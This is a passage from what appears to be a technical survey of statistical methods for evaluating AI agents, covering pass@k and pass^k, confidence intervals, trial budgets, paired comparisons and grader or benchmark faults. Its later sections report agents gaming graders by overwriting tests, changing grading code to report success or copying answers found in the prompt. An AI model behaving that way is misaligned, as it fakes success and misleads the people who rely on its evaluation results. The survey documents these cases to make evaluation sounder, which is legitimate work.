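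The grader checks the final database, and in thirty of the tasks it also checks the agent's last message. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Mean success rate | Solved in all 20 trials | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |
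| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 89.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have means less than a point apart, but Astra was much more consistent across trials of the same task. Astra solved 231 tasks every time, never solved 147 and had mixed results on 129. Kimi solved 68 every time, never solved 31 and had mixed results on 408. Among all 18 models, Astra ranks fifth by mean, second by tasks solved every time and eleventh by tasks solved at least once. Kimi ranks sixth, seventh and first on the same measures.

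These results also show how badly the power shortcut can fail. Claude Opus 5 solved almost half of the tasks in all 20 trials, but would have solved only about 0.03% of them if it had the same 66.5% chance on every task.

Within each of the five business areas, Astra tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks every time. Averages for the areas would hide this and give the wrong impression of the two spreads. Kimi's success rate ranges from 41% on bank support to 82% on retail, while Astra's ranges only from 47% to 72%, so someone who saw only those averages might expect Kimi to be the agent with clear strengths and weaknesses.

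The paper's pass^20 scores are mostly higher than the shares in the table. Li and colleagues used the (c/n)^k shortcut because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than 20 passes. For Kimi, this raises the score from 13.4% to 17.6%. The published score for Claude Opus 5 equals its exact share, so the scores may not all come from the same calculation. Dividing the number of tasks solved every time by 507 gives a score that can be compared across models.

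Every trial opened with the same request, but the simulated customer's later replies could vary, so the mixed results partly reflect different conversations. The models also ran at a medium reasoning setting, and their spreads could differ at a higher one.

### Failures that recur in every attempt

The counts don't show why Astra failed 147 of the tasks in every trial. A benchmark that checks each step of the agent's work can sometimes show that the agent makes the same mistake every time.

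*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality projects. Each analysis depends on intermediate checks. For example, before studying a manufacturing process, the agent must confirm that the measuring gauge is precise enough. If a check fails, the agent must stop or take a different approach, because any later result would be meaningless. The task description doesn't specify which check will fail.

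The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each task. Across the agents, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%, so each agent failed all three attempts on 63% to 77% of the tasks. An agent with a pass@3 of 37% that was equally likely to solve every task would have a pass^3 of only 0.3%, so these agents could solve some tasks repeatedly but rarely or never solved many others.

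The failures were most consistent on 18 tasks that require a different route after a failed check. Only two of the 13 agents solved any of these tasks in all three attempts, and the best agent did so on two tasks. Agents completed the correct route in only six of 234 first attempts. In 216 of those first attempts, the agent went on to calculate how well the process met its specifications, even though the previous analysis had found the process unstable.

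The agents could usually do the statistics. Peng and colleagues built pairs of tasks that lead to the same decision but use different data, so a check passes in one task and fails in the other. On average, the agents chose correctly 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 of the wrong decisions, the agent had correctly recorded that the check failed before it ran the forbidden analysis.

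More attempts under the same instructions rarely help with a mistake like this, but different instructions can. Telling the agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task raised GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions at failed checks from 23% to 79%. It also lowered the model's correct decisions at passed checks from 82% to 67%, because the model stopped more often when it should have continued. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% on the failed checks. A value of p close to zero therefore applies to an agent with particular instructions and does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

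The grading rule was also strict, counting a forbidden analysis as a failure even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts reviewed 32 of these failures and found that 17 reports relied on the invalid result. The other 15 withheld it or used an alternative the experts accepted. A rule based on the final report would have moved some tasks up the threshold curve.

### Does training widen coverage?

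Training changes p, so the two measures can show what kind of improvement it produces. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning, which makes the behaviour that succeeds on attempted tasks more likely. The reward was the benchmark's pass or fail verdict, but the training tasks were separate from the 507 test tasks. The mean success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%.

At k = 2, the sum of pass^2 and pass@2 must have risen by twice that gain, or about 18 points. The identity doesn't determine how the points divide between them. At k = 5 and k = 20, pass@k hardly changed, but Milletarì and Kundu found a clearer improvement in pass^k. The middle and upper part of the threshold curve rose, while the lowest part barely changed.

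The choice of training tasks may explain much of this result. Before training, Li and colleagues estimated how often the model solved each candidate task, and dropped tasks that it appeared to solve less than 8% of the time. During training, the model attempted each task eight times and learned from the differences between better and worse attempts. Eight failures provide no such differences, so the researchers replaced any group in which all the attempts had the same verdict. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task would fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, so this kind of training has little opportunity to reward a first success on such a task.

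Researchers disagree about whether this is a general limit of reinforcement learning. Most of the argument concerns mathematics and programming problems, and it relies on pass@k with a large k. *AGPO* (2026), a paper on a new training method, explains that pass@k is used because a model's mean score mostly reflects its most likely answer, and a majority vote over many attempts can discard a correct answer that appears only rarely. Pass@k counts such rare answers, so it comes closer to the limit of what the model can find.

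Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can narrow coverage. Their trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the versions without this training solved more when both had many attempts. In their account, training made the model more likely to use solutions it could already find and less likely to explore others.

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer and on a wider variety of problems, and found that it could solve some problems that the original model failed in every attempt. If they are right, the narrowing results from how people usually train models and could be avoided.

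The design of the training method seems to matter. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) tested several versions of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One version used more problems in each training step and made more attempts at hard ones. It had the highest pass@1 of the methods compared and matched the best pass@128. Single-attempt success can therefore improve without lowering coverage relative to other training methods. The comparison doesn't show whether coverage grew relative to the untrained model.

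*Beyond Pass@k* objects to the measure itself because, as k grows, pass@k approaches 1 for any problem the model has even a tiny chance of answering correctly. A model that guesses the right answer once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of appearing to solve the problem at k = 256. Part of an untrained model's lead at large k could come from such guesses, especially when the answer is a short number.

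Both sides could also be describing different parts of the same curve. Suppose training raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 on 40% of the problems and lowers it from 0.01 to 0 on another 10%. The share of problems the model solves at least half the time rises by 40 points. But pass@256 falls by about 9 points, because the untrained model had about a 92% chance of solving each problem in the second group at least once in 256 attempts. A user who gets one attempt would see a large improvement, while someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check every answer would lose problems that the old model could solve.

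## How many trials and how many environments

Each measure so far gives a single estimate, and the true value could be well above or below it. Running more trials narrows the range of plausible values for p in each environment, while adding environments makes the average a better guide to situations outside the test. Both cost money, so an evaluator has to decide how to divide the budget between them.

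### What a few trials show about one environment

An agent with a success probability of p = 0.2 in an environment fails all five trials 33% of the time. In a benchmark of 100 such environments, it would fail every trial in about 33.

After n straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success probability p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05, because any higher p would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. The same reasoning gives a lower bound after n straight successes.

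| Trials | Upper bound on p after no successes | Lower bound on p after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

Demonstrating high reliability therefore takes many trials. An agent needs 29 successes in a row before the lower bound passes 90%, and 299 before it passes 99%. Allowing for one failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 90% claim to 46. Finding a weak ability takes just as many trials as the 90% claim does without failures, since 29 trials give a 95% chance of at least one success when p = 0.1.

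A perfect record over a few trials is also weak evidence of reliability over longer use. Five passes in five trials give a pass^5 estimate of 100%, but the true success rate p could be as low as 55%. At that rate, five more attempts would all succeed only 5% of the time.

For mixed results, an exact interval uses the same logic at both ends. After three passes in five trials, it runs from 15% to 95%. If p were below 15%, three or more passes would happen less than 2.5% of the time, and if p were above 95%, so would three or fewer. The method is called exact because it uses the true probabilities of each count instead of an approximation. Its intervals contain the true p at least 95% of the time, and often more, so they tend to be wide.

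A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about p, called a prior, and updates it with the trial results. If the prior makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, c successes in n trials give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Three passes in five give an estimate of 57%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 88%. Zero passes in five give an estimate of 14%, with a 95% chance that p is below 39%. These ranges are narrower than the exact ones because the prior adds information, which could be wrong.

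The prior can also come from the agent's results in other environments, as in Verine and colleagues' method. The beta distribution fitted earlier to Agent C's results would put p at about 10% in each of the agent's two blank rows, which is too high if the agent can't solve those environments at all.

Many evaluators report a simpler figure, the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For one environment, they calculate it as the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed success rate c/n. Three passes in five give 60% with a standard error of 22 points. But the formula gives zero when r is 0 or 1, even though five passes in five don't prove that the agent never fails. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the standard errors of pass@k and pass^k are also zero in these cases when evaluators substitute the observed rate for p.

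With the true p, the standard error of pass^k has an exact formula. It depends on how much the groups of k trials overlap. If two groups share r trials, they contain 2k − r different trials, so both groups succeed with probability p^(2k−r). The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is the sum over r of

(chance that two random groups share r trials) × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)).

For p = 0.5, k = 2 and n = 5, two random pairs of trials share exactly one trial 60% of the time and both trials 10% of the time. The standard error is 0.24, almost as large as the true pass^2 of 0.25. Twenty trials would reduce it to 0.11. Replacing p with 1 − p in the formula gives the variance for pass@k.

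### Dividing a budget between trials and environments

With many environments, the average has two sources of error. The evaluator may happen to choose unusually easy or hard environments, and the agent may be lucky or unlucky in its trials. For the mean success rate, Milletarì and Kundu combine the two as

variance of the mean = (variance of p)/M + (average of p(1 − p))/(nM).

More environments reduce both terms, while more trials in each environment reduce only the second. The formula assumes that the evaluator draws the environments independently from some larger population.

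Suppose the evaluator can run 100 trials and p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p is then 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The table gives the standard errors for four ways of dividing the trials.

| Environments | Trials in each | Mean success rate | pass^2 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.050 | cannot estimate | cannot estimate |
| 50 | 2 | 0.058 | 0.067 | cannot estimate |
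| 20 | 5 | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.095 |

Running a single trial in each of 100 environments gives the best estimate of the mean, but it doesn't show whether a success would repeat. In this example, the best way to estimate pass^k is to run k trials per environment, the minimum needed, in as many environments as the budget allows. The standard errors for pass@2 and pass@5 are the same as for pass^2 and pass^5, because high and low values of p are equally common.

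The best division depends on how p varies across environments. If p were 0.5 in every environment, the four designs would estimate the mean equally well, but five trials in each of 20 environments would estimate pass^2 better than two trials in each of 50, because five trials contain ten pairs and two contain only one.

The results also have uses besides computing an average. An operator deciding which environments to hand over to a person needs a reliable estimate for each one, and two trials per environment are far too few.

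New environments can cost much more than new trials, since someone has to write the task, build the starting state and check the grader. A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of trials for estimating the mean. It is the square root of

(cost of an environment ÷ cost of a trial) × (average of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of p).

If p is spread evenly, the second ratio is 2. The formula then gives four trials per environment if building an environment costs as much as eight trials, and ten if it costs as much as 50. When the environments already exist, the formula implies running as many of them as possible, once each.

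### These environments or others like them

Which error to report depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A company that tests an agent on the 20 jobs the agent will do needs to know its average on those jobs, and enough trials can make the error in that average as small as the company likes. A researcher who wants to predict performance on other jobs of the same kind has to include the variation between environments in the error.

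Milletarì and Kundu show the difference with simulated results. They drew 20 values of p evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 20 trials for each. The overall success rate was 48.25%. They then calculated the standard error from the same 400 results in different ways.

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Luck in the trials only | 0.020 |
| All 400 trials treated as separate environments | 0.025 |
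| Luck in the trials and choice of environments | 0.073 |

The first figure applies to the 20 simulated environments, the third applies to the population they came from, and the second applies to neither. Using the second figure for the wider population would give a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%, when the correct interval is about 34% to 63%. Running more trials in the same environments would make the mistake worse, because the second figure keeps shrinking while the correct one levels off. With 20 environments and this spread of p, the standard error would typically still be about 0.065 even with unlimited trials.

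A Bayesian interval can also apply to only one of the two claims. Hariri and colleagues' formula combines the uncertainty about p for each tested question, so it covers only those questions. For Agent C, it gives a standard error of 4.7 points around the mean of 50%. To generalise to similar environments, the evaluator would use the spread of the agent's ten success rates, which gives a standard error of 12.4 points.

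Resampling whole environments is a practical way to include both sources of error. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark, ran each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks. It then used bootstrapping to get a 95% interval, drawing 480 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the mean 10,000 times. Each draw kept all eight trials of a task together, so the extra trials didn't count as extra tasks. If p were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a test of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

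If an agent passes every trial, every bootstrap resample also scores 100%, and the interval again has zero width. Bootstrapping also treats the environments as unrelated. If a benchmark has 100 environments made from ten templates, the evaluator should resample the templates, because the agent may pass or fail all versions of a template together.

Some uncertainty comes from sources other than the choice of environments, such as the harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of agents would stay the same with new tasks, new harnesses or another benchmark. It uses generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these conditions. An evaluator can then predict how much each kind of extra testing would help. For example, if one model suits the test's harness unusually well, adding tasks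 only confirms an advantage that could disappear with another harness.

*terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reanalyses the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. The top two agents were statistically tied when the analysis resampled whole tasks. The choice of harness moved one agent's score by about 4 points, at least as much as the gaps between the leaders. The analysis could not compare different agents on the same harness, because each harness in the data ran only one agent.

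### Comparing two agents

Two agents usually do badly in many of the same environments, so an evaluator should test them in the same environments and compare their results environment by environment. Suppose both agents have the same p in each environment, and p is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 across environments. Each agent runs ten trials in each of the same 50 environments, which gives its mean a standard error of 4.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the means would be 6.3 points if the means were independent, but it is only 2.6 points because an unusually hard set of environments lowers both means equally.

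To use this advantage, the evaluator subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's in each environment. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of M. It includes both luck in the trials and variation across environments in the true gap between the agents. The same approach works for pass@k and pass^k. With bootstrapping, the evaluator resamples whole environments, keeping both agents' results for each environment together.

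Milletarì and Kundu ran the Qwen model 20 times on the same tasks before training and 20 times after. On the 98 retail tasks, its mean rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. The published standard error for this 3.9-point gain is 0.8 points, so the gain is almost five standard errors. It would look like noise if someone treated the two results as independent, because each mean has a standard error of about 4 points.

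However, judging from the published means and errors, the 0.8-point error is about what luck in the trials would produce by itself. The result is therefore strong evidence of improvement on these 98 tasks but weaker evidence about other retail tasks. After training, the success rate rose on 45 tasks and fell on 16, and this variation would add to the error for a claim about retail tasks in general.

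Their test of individual tasks is less dependable. It flagged about 160 of the 507 changes as too large to be due to chance, using the standard error that falls to zero at 0 or 20 passes. A task that went from no passes in 20 to four would count as a real improvement, but if nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would still have about an 11% chance of occurring under an exact test. Testing 507 tasks at the usual 5% level would also flag up to about 25 by chance. Most of the 160 changes are probably real, but someone looking for tasks that got worse should rerun the flagged ones before drawing conclusions.

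Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two older tests for paired data in their study of agents that operate desktop software. McNemar's test asks whether a change affects how many tasks the agent solves in every run. It counts the tasks that become consistently solved, b, and those that stop being so, d. The test statistic is

(b − d)² / (b + d).

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. With 30 gains and 12 losses, for example, the statistic is 7.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 130 gains and 112 losses, the net gain is the same but the statistic is only 1.3.

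The Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes tasks that McNemar's test leaves out, such as one that goes from one success in three trials to two. For each task, the evaluator subtracts the old number of successes from the new one, drops the tasks with no change and ranks the rest by the size of the change. The evaluator then checks whether the ranks of the improvements add up to more than chance would explain.

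The table shows results for five changes, with three runs per task. Each cell gives the net number of tasks that became consistently solved, followed by the average change in successes per task. A dagger marks results that would be less than 5% likely by chance.

| Change | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes to the computer | −10, −0.03 | −20†, −0.08† | −1, +0.03 |
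| Clearer requests | +48†, +0.33† | +22†, +0.09 | +9, +0.14† |
| Up to five retries, told only that it failed | +41†, +0.22† | +20†, +0.09 | +50†, +0.35† |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | +68†, +0.47† | +34†, +0.22† | +100†, +0.66† |
| Plan drawn from earlier runs, compared with clearer requests alone | +15, +0.09† | −15†, −0.06† | +19†, +0.04 |

The two tests sometimes disagree because one measures total successes and the other measures consistent success. Clearer requests gave Kimi significantly more successes, but few of the tasks reached three out of three. Plans drawn from earlier runs made Kimi consistent on more tasks with little change in its total number of successes. GPT-5's net loss of ten tasks after the cosmetic changes was not significant at the 5% level, so at least 28 tasks must have gained or lost consistent success.

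Useful feedback helped all three models more than a bare retry did. But the language model that gave the feedback drew on the grading, as did the clearer requests. The comparison for cosmetic changes is also weaker than it looks, because each set of three runs on the altered computers reused one run from the original, leaving only two new runs to show any effect.

"Solved every time" is a noisy label after only three runs. An agent with p = 0.8 on a task would succeed in all three about half the time, so the label would change between two identical sets of runs about half the time. This noise makes real differences between the settings harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either one. The study also included dozens of significance tests, so one or two of the significant results could be chance.

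### How small a difference a test can detect

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can calculate how many runs it needs. Bjarnason and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, using the variation they had measured between complete runs of its 500 problems. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the improvement to detect, each agent needs about

15.7 × σ²/δ²

runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

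With the typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Detecting 2 points would take two runs with the σ of the least variable agent in the study (0.7 points) and 13 with that of the most variable (1.8 points).

These numbers apply only to a benchmark of 500 problems, where nine runs make 4,500 trials for each agent. On a benchmark of 50 similar problems, the standard deviation between runs would be about three times as large, so each agent would need around 90 runs to detect a 2-point difference, which is again about 4,500 trials.

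The calculation also applies only to the problems in the benchmark. Suppose the true gap between two agents varies across problems with a standard deviation of 20 points. To detect an average gap of 2 points on similar problems, an evaluator would need almost 800 problems, even with unlimited trials on each.

Hariri and colleagues needed a similarly large number of trials to distinguish two models in a simulation with 30 questions. The models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials per question, the better model ranked higher 84% of the time. Raising that to about 95% took 199 trials per question, or almost 6,000 trials for each model.

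They also compared ranking methods on four sets of competition mathematics problems. When they ranked 11 models by mean success rate, the order settled after an average of 44 trials per question on one set and 27 on another. Ranking by the best version of pass@k took about 70 and 49 trials on the same two sets. On a third set, AIME 2025, neither ranking reliably settled within 80 trials.

This comparison favours the mean, because Hariri and colleagues used the ranking by mean after all 80 trials as the correct answer. When pass@k rightly ranks models differently, that counts as an error. The result still shows that a ranking by mean needs fewer trials, which matters if the evaluator wants to know the mean.

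Their Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior always ranks models in the same order as the plain mean, provided each model has the same number of trials. It adds an interval around each score. Their simple rule is to name a winner only when the intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference, since two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. The rule also doesn't use any advantage from pairing.

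Results from an older version of a model can provide the prior for a new version. In another simulation, including a few trials of the old model improved the ranking when the new models had few trials. Including too many made the ranking worse once more new results were available, because the old results outweighed the new ones.

An evaluator can also add trials until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance, as Hariri and colleagues suggest. Adding trials until one agent appears to be ahead is unreliable, because chance alone will eventually produce a lead.

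Rankings by pass^k or pass@k need the same care as rankings by the mean. Milletarì and Kundu mention two anonymous ICLR 2027 submissions on the uncertainty of these scores. One is about whether pass^k rankings of agents are real, and the other is about estimating both scores from fewer trials. According to Milletarì and Kundu, neither covers how uncertainty in individual tasks carries through to averages over tasks and groups of tasks.

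### Successes too rare to observe

Some evaluations test whether an agent can do something at all, such as carry out a cyberattack. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of success per trial needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each trial takes hours, this may be impractical, and no successes in 100 trials would only show that the agent's success rate is probably below 3%.

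In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate such small chances without observing a complete success. In one, the evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. The evaluator then measures how often the agent reaches each milestone when started from the previous one, and multiplies these rates.

Suppose a task has two halves that take equal work, and the agent completes each half in 5% of attempts. It completes the whole task 0.25% of the time, so 100 full trials would have a 78% chance of producing no successes. With the same amount of work, the evaluator could run 100 trials of each half and multiply the two success rates. That estimate would be zero only about 1% of the time, and its variance would be about a tenth as large.

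If the agent never reaches a milestone, an expert helps it. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the expert picks the first one on the list that seems to make progress. Picking an action further down the list counts as more help. The method measures this help in bits and halves the estimated chance of success for every bit.

As a last resort, the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to produce the exact text of a solution written by a person. This ignores every other solution, so it can greatly underestimate the model's chance of solving the task.

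Other researchers later tested these methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with the real success rates over 100 trials. The milestone method worked well when a pass required the agent to reach every milestone in order. For nine of the ten tasks, the real rate was within the estimate's 97.5% interval.

When only the final answer counted, the method usually gave estimates that were too low, and seven of the ten intervals missed the real rate. The agents had found routes that skipped some of the milestones. On one task, the agent gave the right final answer in 3% of trials, but the milestone estimate was 0.1% and its upper limit was 0.3%. That estimate would have falsely reassured an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability.

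The estimate can also depend heavily on the starting point for each milestone. On one task, only seven of 100 trials reached the first milestone, and the work in those seven was poor. The overall estimate was well below the real rate of 1% when the second stage started from this work, but 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution.

A more basic flaw of the expert method is that choosing the first action on the list still counts as one bit. Ten trivial steps at the end of a task would therefore reduce the estimate about a thousandfold while hardly changing the agent's real chance of success. An easy task with many steps can get the same score as a hard task with few, so no formula can turn the score into a success rate. On one task with a real success rate of 30%, the method estimated 5%.

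The researchers suggested that, at each step, the expert should instead record the share of proposed actions that make progress, then choose the best action and continue. Multiplying the shares from all the steps gives an estimate of the success rate. The estimate was 29.8% for the same task, and 8% for another task whose real rate was 20%. The researchers had not yet tested the method on tasks where success is truly rare, and they recommended relying only on complete trials for decisions about safety.

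Milestones can still work where a task has only one sensible route, such as finding a Bitcoin wallet on a computer and then moving the money out of it. For most other tasks, an evaluator who can't run more trials can report how many they ran and the upper bound on p.

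## When verdicts or environments are wrong

Confidence intervals account for chance variation between trials but not for verdict errors, which are either false passes (the grader passes a failed trial) or false fails (it fails a successful one). Even rare errors can distort measured reliability and comprehensiveness, and running more trials often makes the distortion worse.

### How small errors add up

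Suppose the grader passes 2% of failed trials at random. In an environment the agent never solves, each trial correctly gets a fail with probability 0.98, so all n trials do with probability 0.98^n. The chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.98^n,

which is 10% for five trials and 33% for 20. One pass is enough for an environment to count as solved, so comprehensiveness is too high.

If the grader wrongly fails some successful trials, measured reliability will be too low. With a 2% rate of such errors, an agent that always succeeds passes all n trials with probability 0.98^n, which is 90% for five trials and 67% for 20.

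The next table shows how both error rates affect the results of an agent that, like Agent A, always succeeds in half of its environments and never in the rest. The results are averages over many repetitions of the test.

| Trials in each environment | Mean success rate | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 20 | 50% | 67% | 33% |

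Every figure should be 50%. The mean is still correct because the two kinds of error cancel out, so it doesn't reveal the problem. After 20 trials, an agent whose results never vary seems to have mixed results in a third of its environments.

In general, if e is the false-pass rate and f the false-fail rate, a trial gets a pass with probability

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)e.

Putting this in place of p in the formulas for pass^k and pass@k gives the scores that an evaluator would see on average.

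Language models used as graders can make far more errors than this. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested two grading methods on 62 τ-bench runs, of which only ten had succeeded. The older method passed 9 of the 52 failed runs and failed 8 of the 10 successful ones. At those rates, an agent that always succeeded would be passed in 20% of trials and one that always failed in 17%, so the verdicts would barely distinguish the two. The newer method gave six false passes and the same eight false fails. It caught one run in which the agent had listed the savings from downgrading some flights but never made the change. Ten successful runs are too few to estimate the false-fail rate precisely.

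All these calculations assume that errors occur independently in each trial, but some errors recur in every trial. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In those tasks the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. The do-nothing agent passes them every time, so its pass^k and pass@k are both 38% for every k, and running more trials would only make it look more reliable.

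### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed all of τ-bench's airline tasks by hand and found other faults in about half. In one task, the answer key required the agent to send the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another task's key accepted only one number of bags when the rules allowed several.

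The researchers also found that 31 of the 50 sets of customer instructions were too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two cards and the grader accepted only one. An agent that chose between them at random would pass half its trials but pass five in a row only 3% of the time. Vague instructions can therefore make a dependable agent look erratic, whereas a wrong answer key tends to make it fail repeatedly. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that the dataset's faults limited airline scores to about 70%.

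Because of these findings, the Princeton researchers dropped 24 of the 50 tasks from their main results. Their website still publishes both sets of scores, as *τ-bench (airline, original)* and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The table gives averages over the 13 agents listed for each.

| | All 50 tasks | 26 remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (mean success rate) | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
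| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if its correct solution is marked wrong because of an error in the answer key. Dropping the faulty tasks removes this penalty.

Average consistency did not change, probably because the faults affected it in both directions. An environment that fails every trial has an outcome consistency of 1, so removing it lowers the average. Removing an environment with mixed results usually raises the average.

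Pass^k changed much more in a separate study of the same benchmark. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised average pass^5 over 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that average pass^5 on the faulty tasks was about 1.6%.

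The researchers first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and that stronger agents failed relatively more often. Dropping tasks for low scores alone would raise the average even if the tasks were just hard. To avoid this, they had language models compare each transcript with the answer key without seeing the verdict, and then checked every task themselves. They discovered only afterwards that Cuadron and colleagues had already found many of the same faults.

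In March 2026, the maintainers of the benchmark that Yao and colleagues created released corrected tasks and marked the original version as outdated. An intermediate version, τ²-bench, also had errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked to cancel two reservations and wanted the total cost of any others. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708. The answer key gave $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations, so an agent that made the same mistake would have passed.

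### Environments that are broken

A row with no passes may mean that the task is too hard for the agent or that nobody could pass it. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues examined 125 tasks that no agent had legitimately solved during the development of Terminal-Bench 3. They checked whether the task author's own solution passed, whether infrastructure had caused the failures, and whether an agent could bypass the grader.

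| What the evidence showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Author's solution passed and no other fault was apparent | 78 |
| Author's solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting round the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

In one of the eight infrastructure cases, all 18 trials broke down before the agent did any substantial work. A benchmark that kept this task would report 0% for it, the same score as a task that agents had properly attempted and failed.

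Even the 78 tasks in the first row may be unsound. The researchers had only one run of the author's solution for 53 of them, and a grader that accepts that solution may still reject other correct ones.

Low pass rates don't identify broken tasks either. Among tasks that reviewers rejected, ambiguous ones averaged a 17% pass rate and broken or unpredictable ones 18%. Tasks rejected as too hard, or because the grader was too closely tied to one solution, averaged 10%.

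An environment can also break after its release. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. An evaluator who ran five trials before such a change and five after it might wrongly conclude that the agent was unreliable.

Other environments have shortcuts that let an agent pass even if it lacks the ability being tested. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the tests that graded them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without completing any jobs.

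### Agents that exploit the grader

Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents took shortcuts by looking up published answers, copying a fix from a project's later history, or changing the grading code to report success.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a medical task that required it to calculate a value. The prompt happened to contain the value, and the agent copied it. The grader checked only the answer, so the pass looked the same as if the agent had done the calculation. When the researchers repeated the task five times, the agent got full marks three times and zero twice.

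A shortcut that works every time makes an agent look perfectly reliable, and one the agent finds only occasionally makes it look more comprehensive. Kirgis and colleagues expect stronger agents to find more shortcuts. If so, false passes will become more common as agents improve, and evaluators can't assume that an error rate measured on an older agent applies to a newer one.

One objection is that finding an unexpected route is a sign of ability, and that only the outcome matters in real work. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a flaw in the test may not carry over. This seems right when an agent copies answers or alters the grader, but a legitimate method that the task's author didn't foresee should still count as a success.

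### Trials that infrastructure spoils

A trial can also fail because a server crashes or the account paying for the model runs out of money, and researchers handle such trials differently. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) gives an answer no credit when the grader times out, but records the result as missing when a larger failure prevents the evaluation from finishing. Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs spoiled by infrastructure failures.

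Excluding a trial reduces n for that environment. Suppose an agent has four passes and one crash in an environment. If the crash counts as a failure, the success rate is 80% and pass^4 is 20%. If the evaluator excludes the crash, n falls to four and both scores become 100%. The evaluator then can't calculate pass^5 for that environment without a replacement trial, and leaving the environment out would also reduce M.

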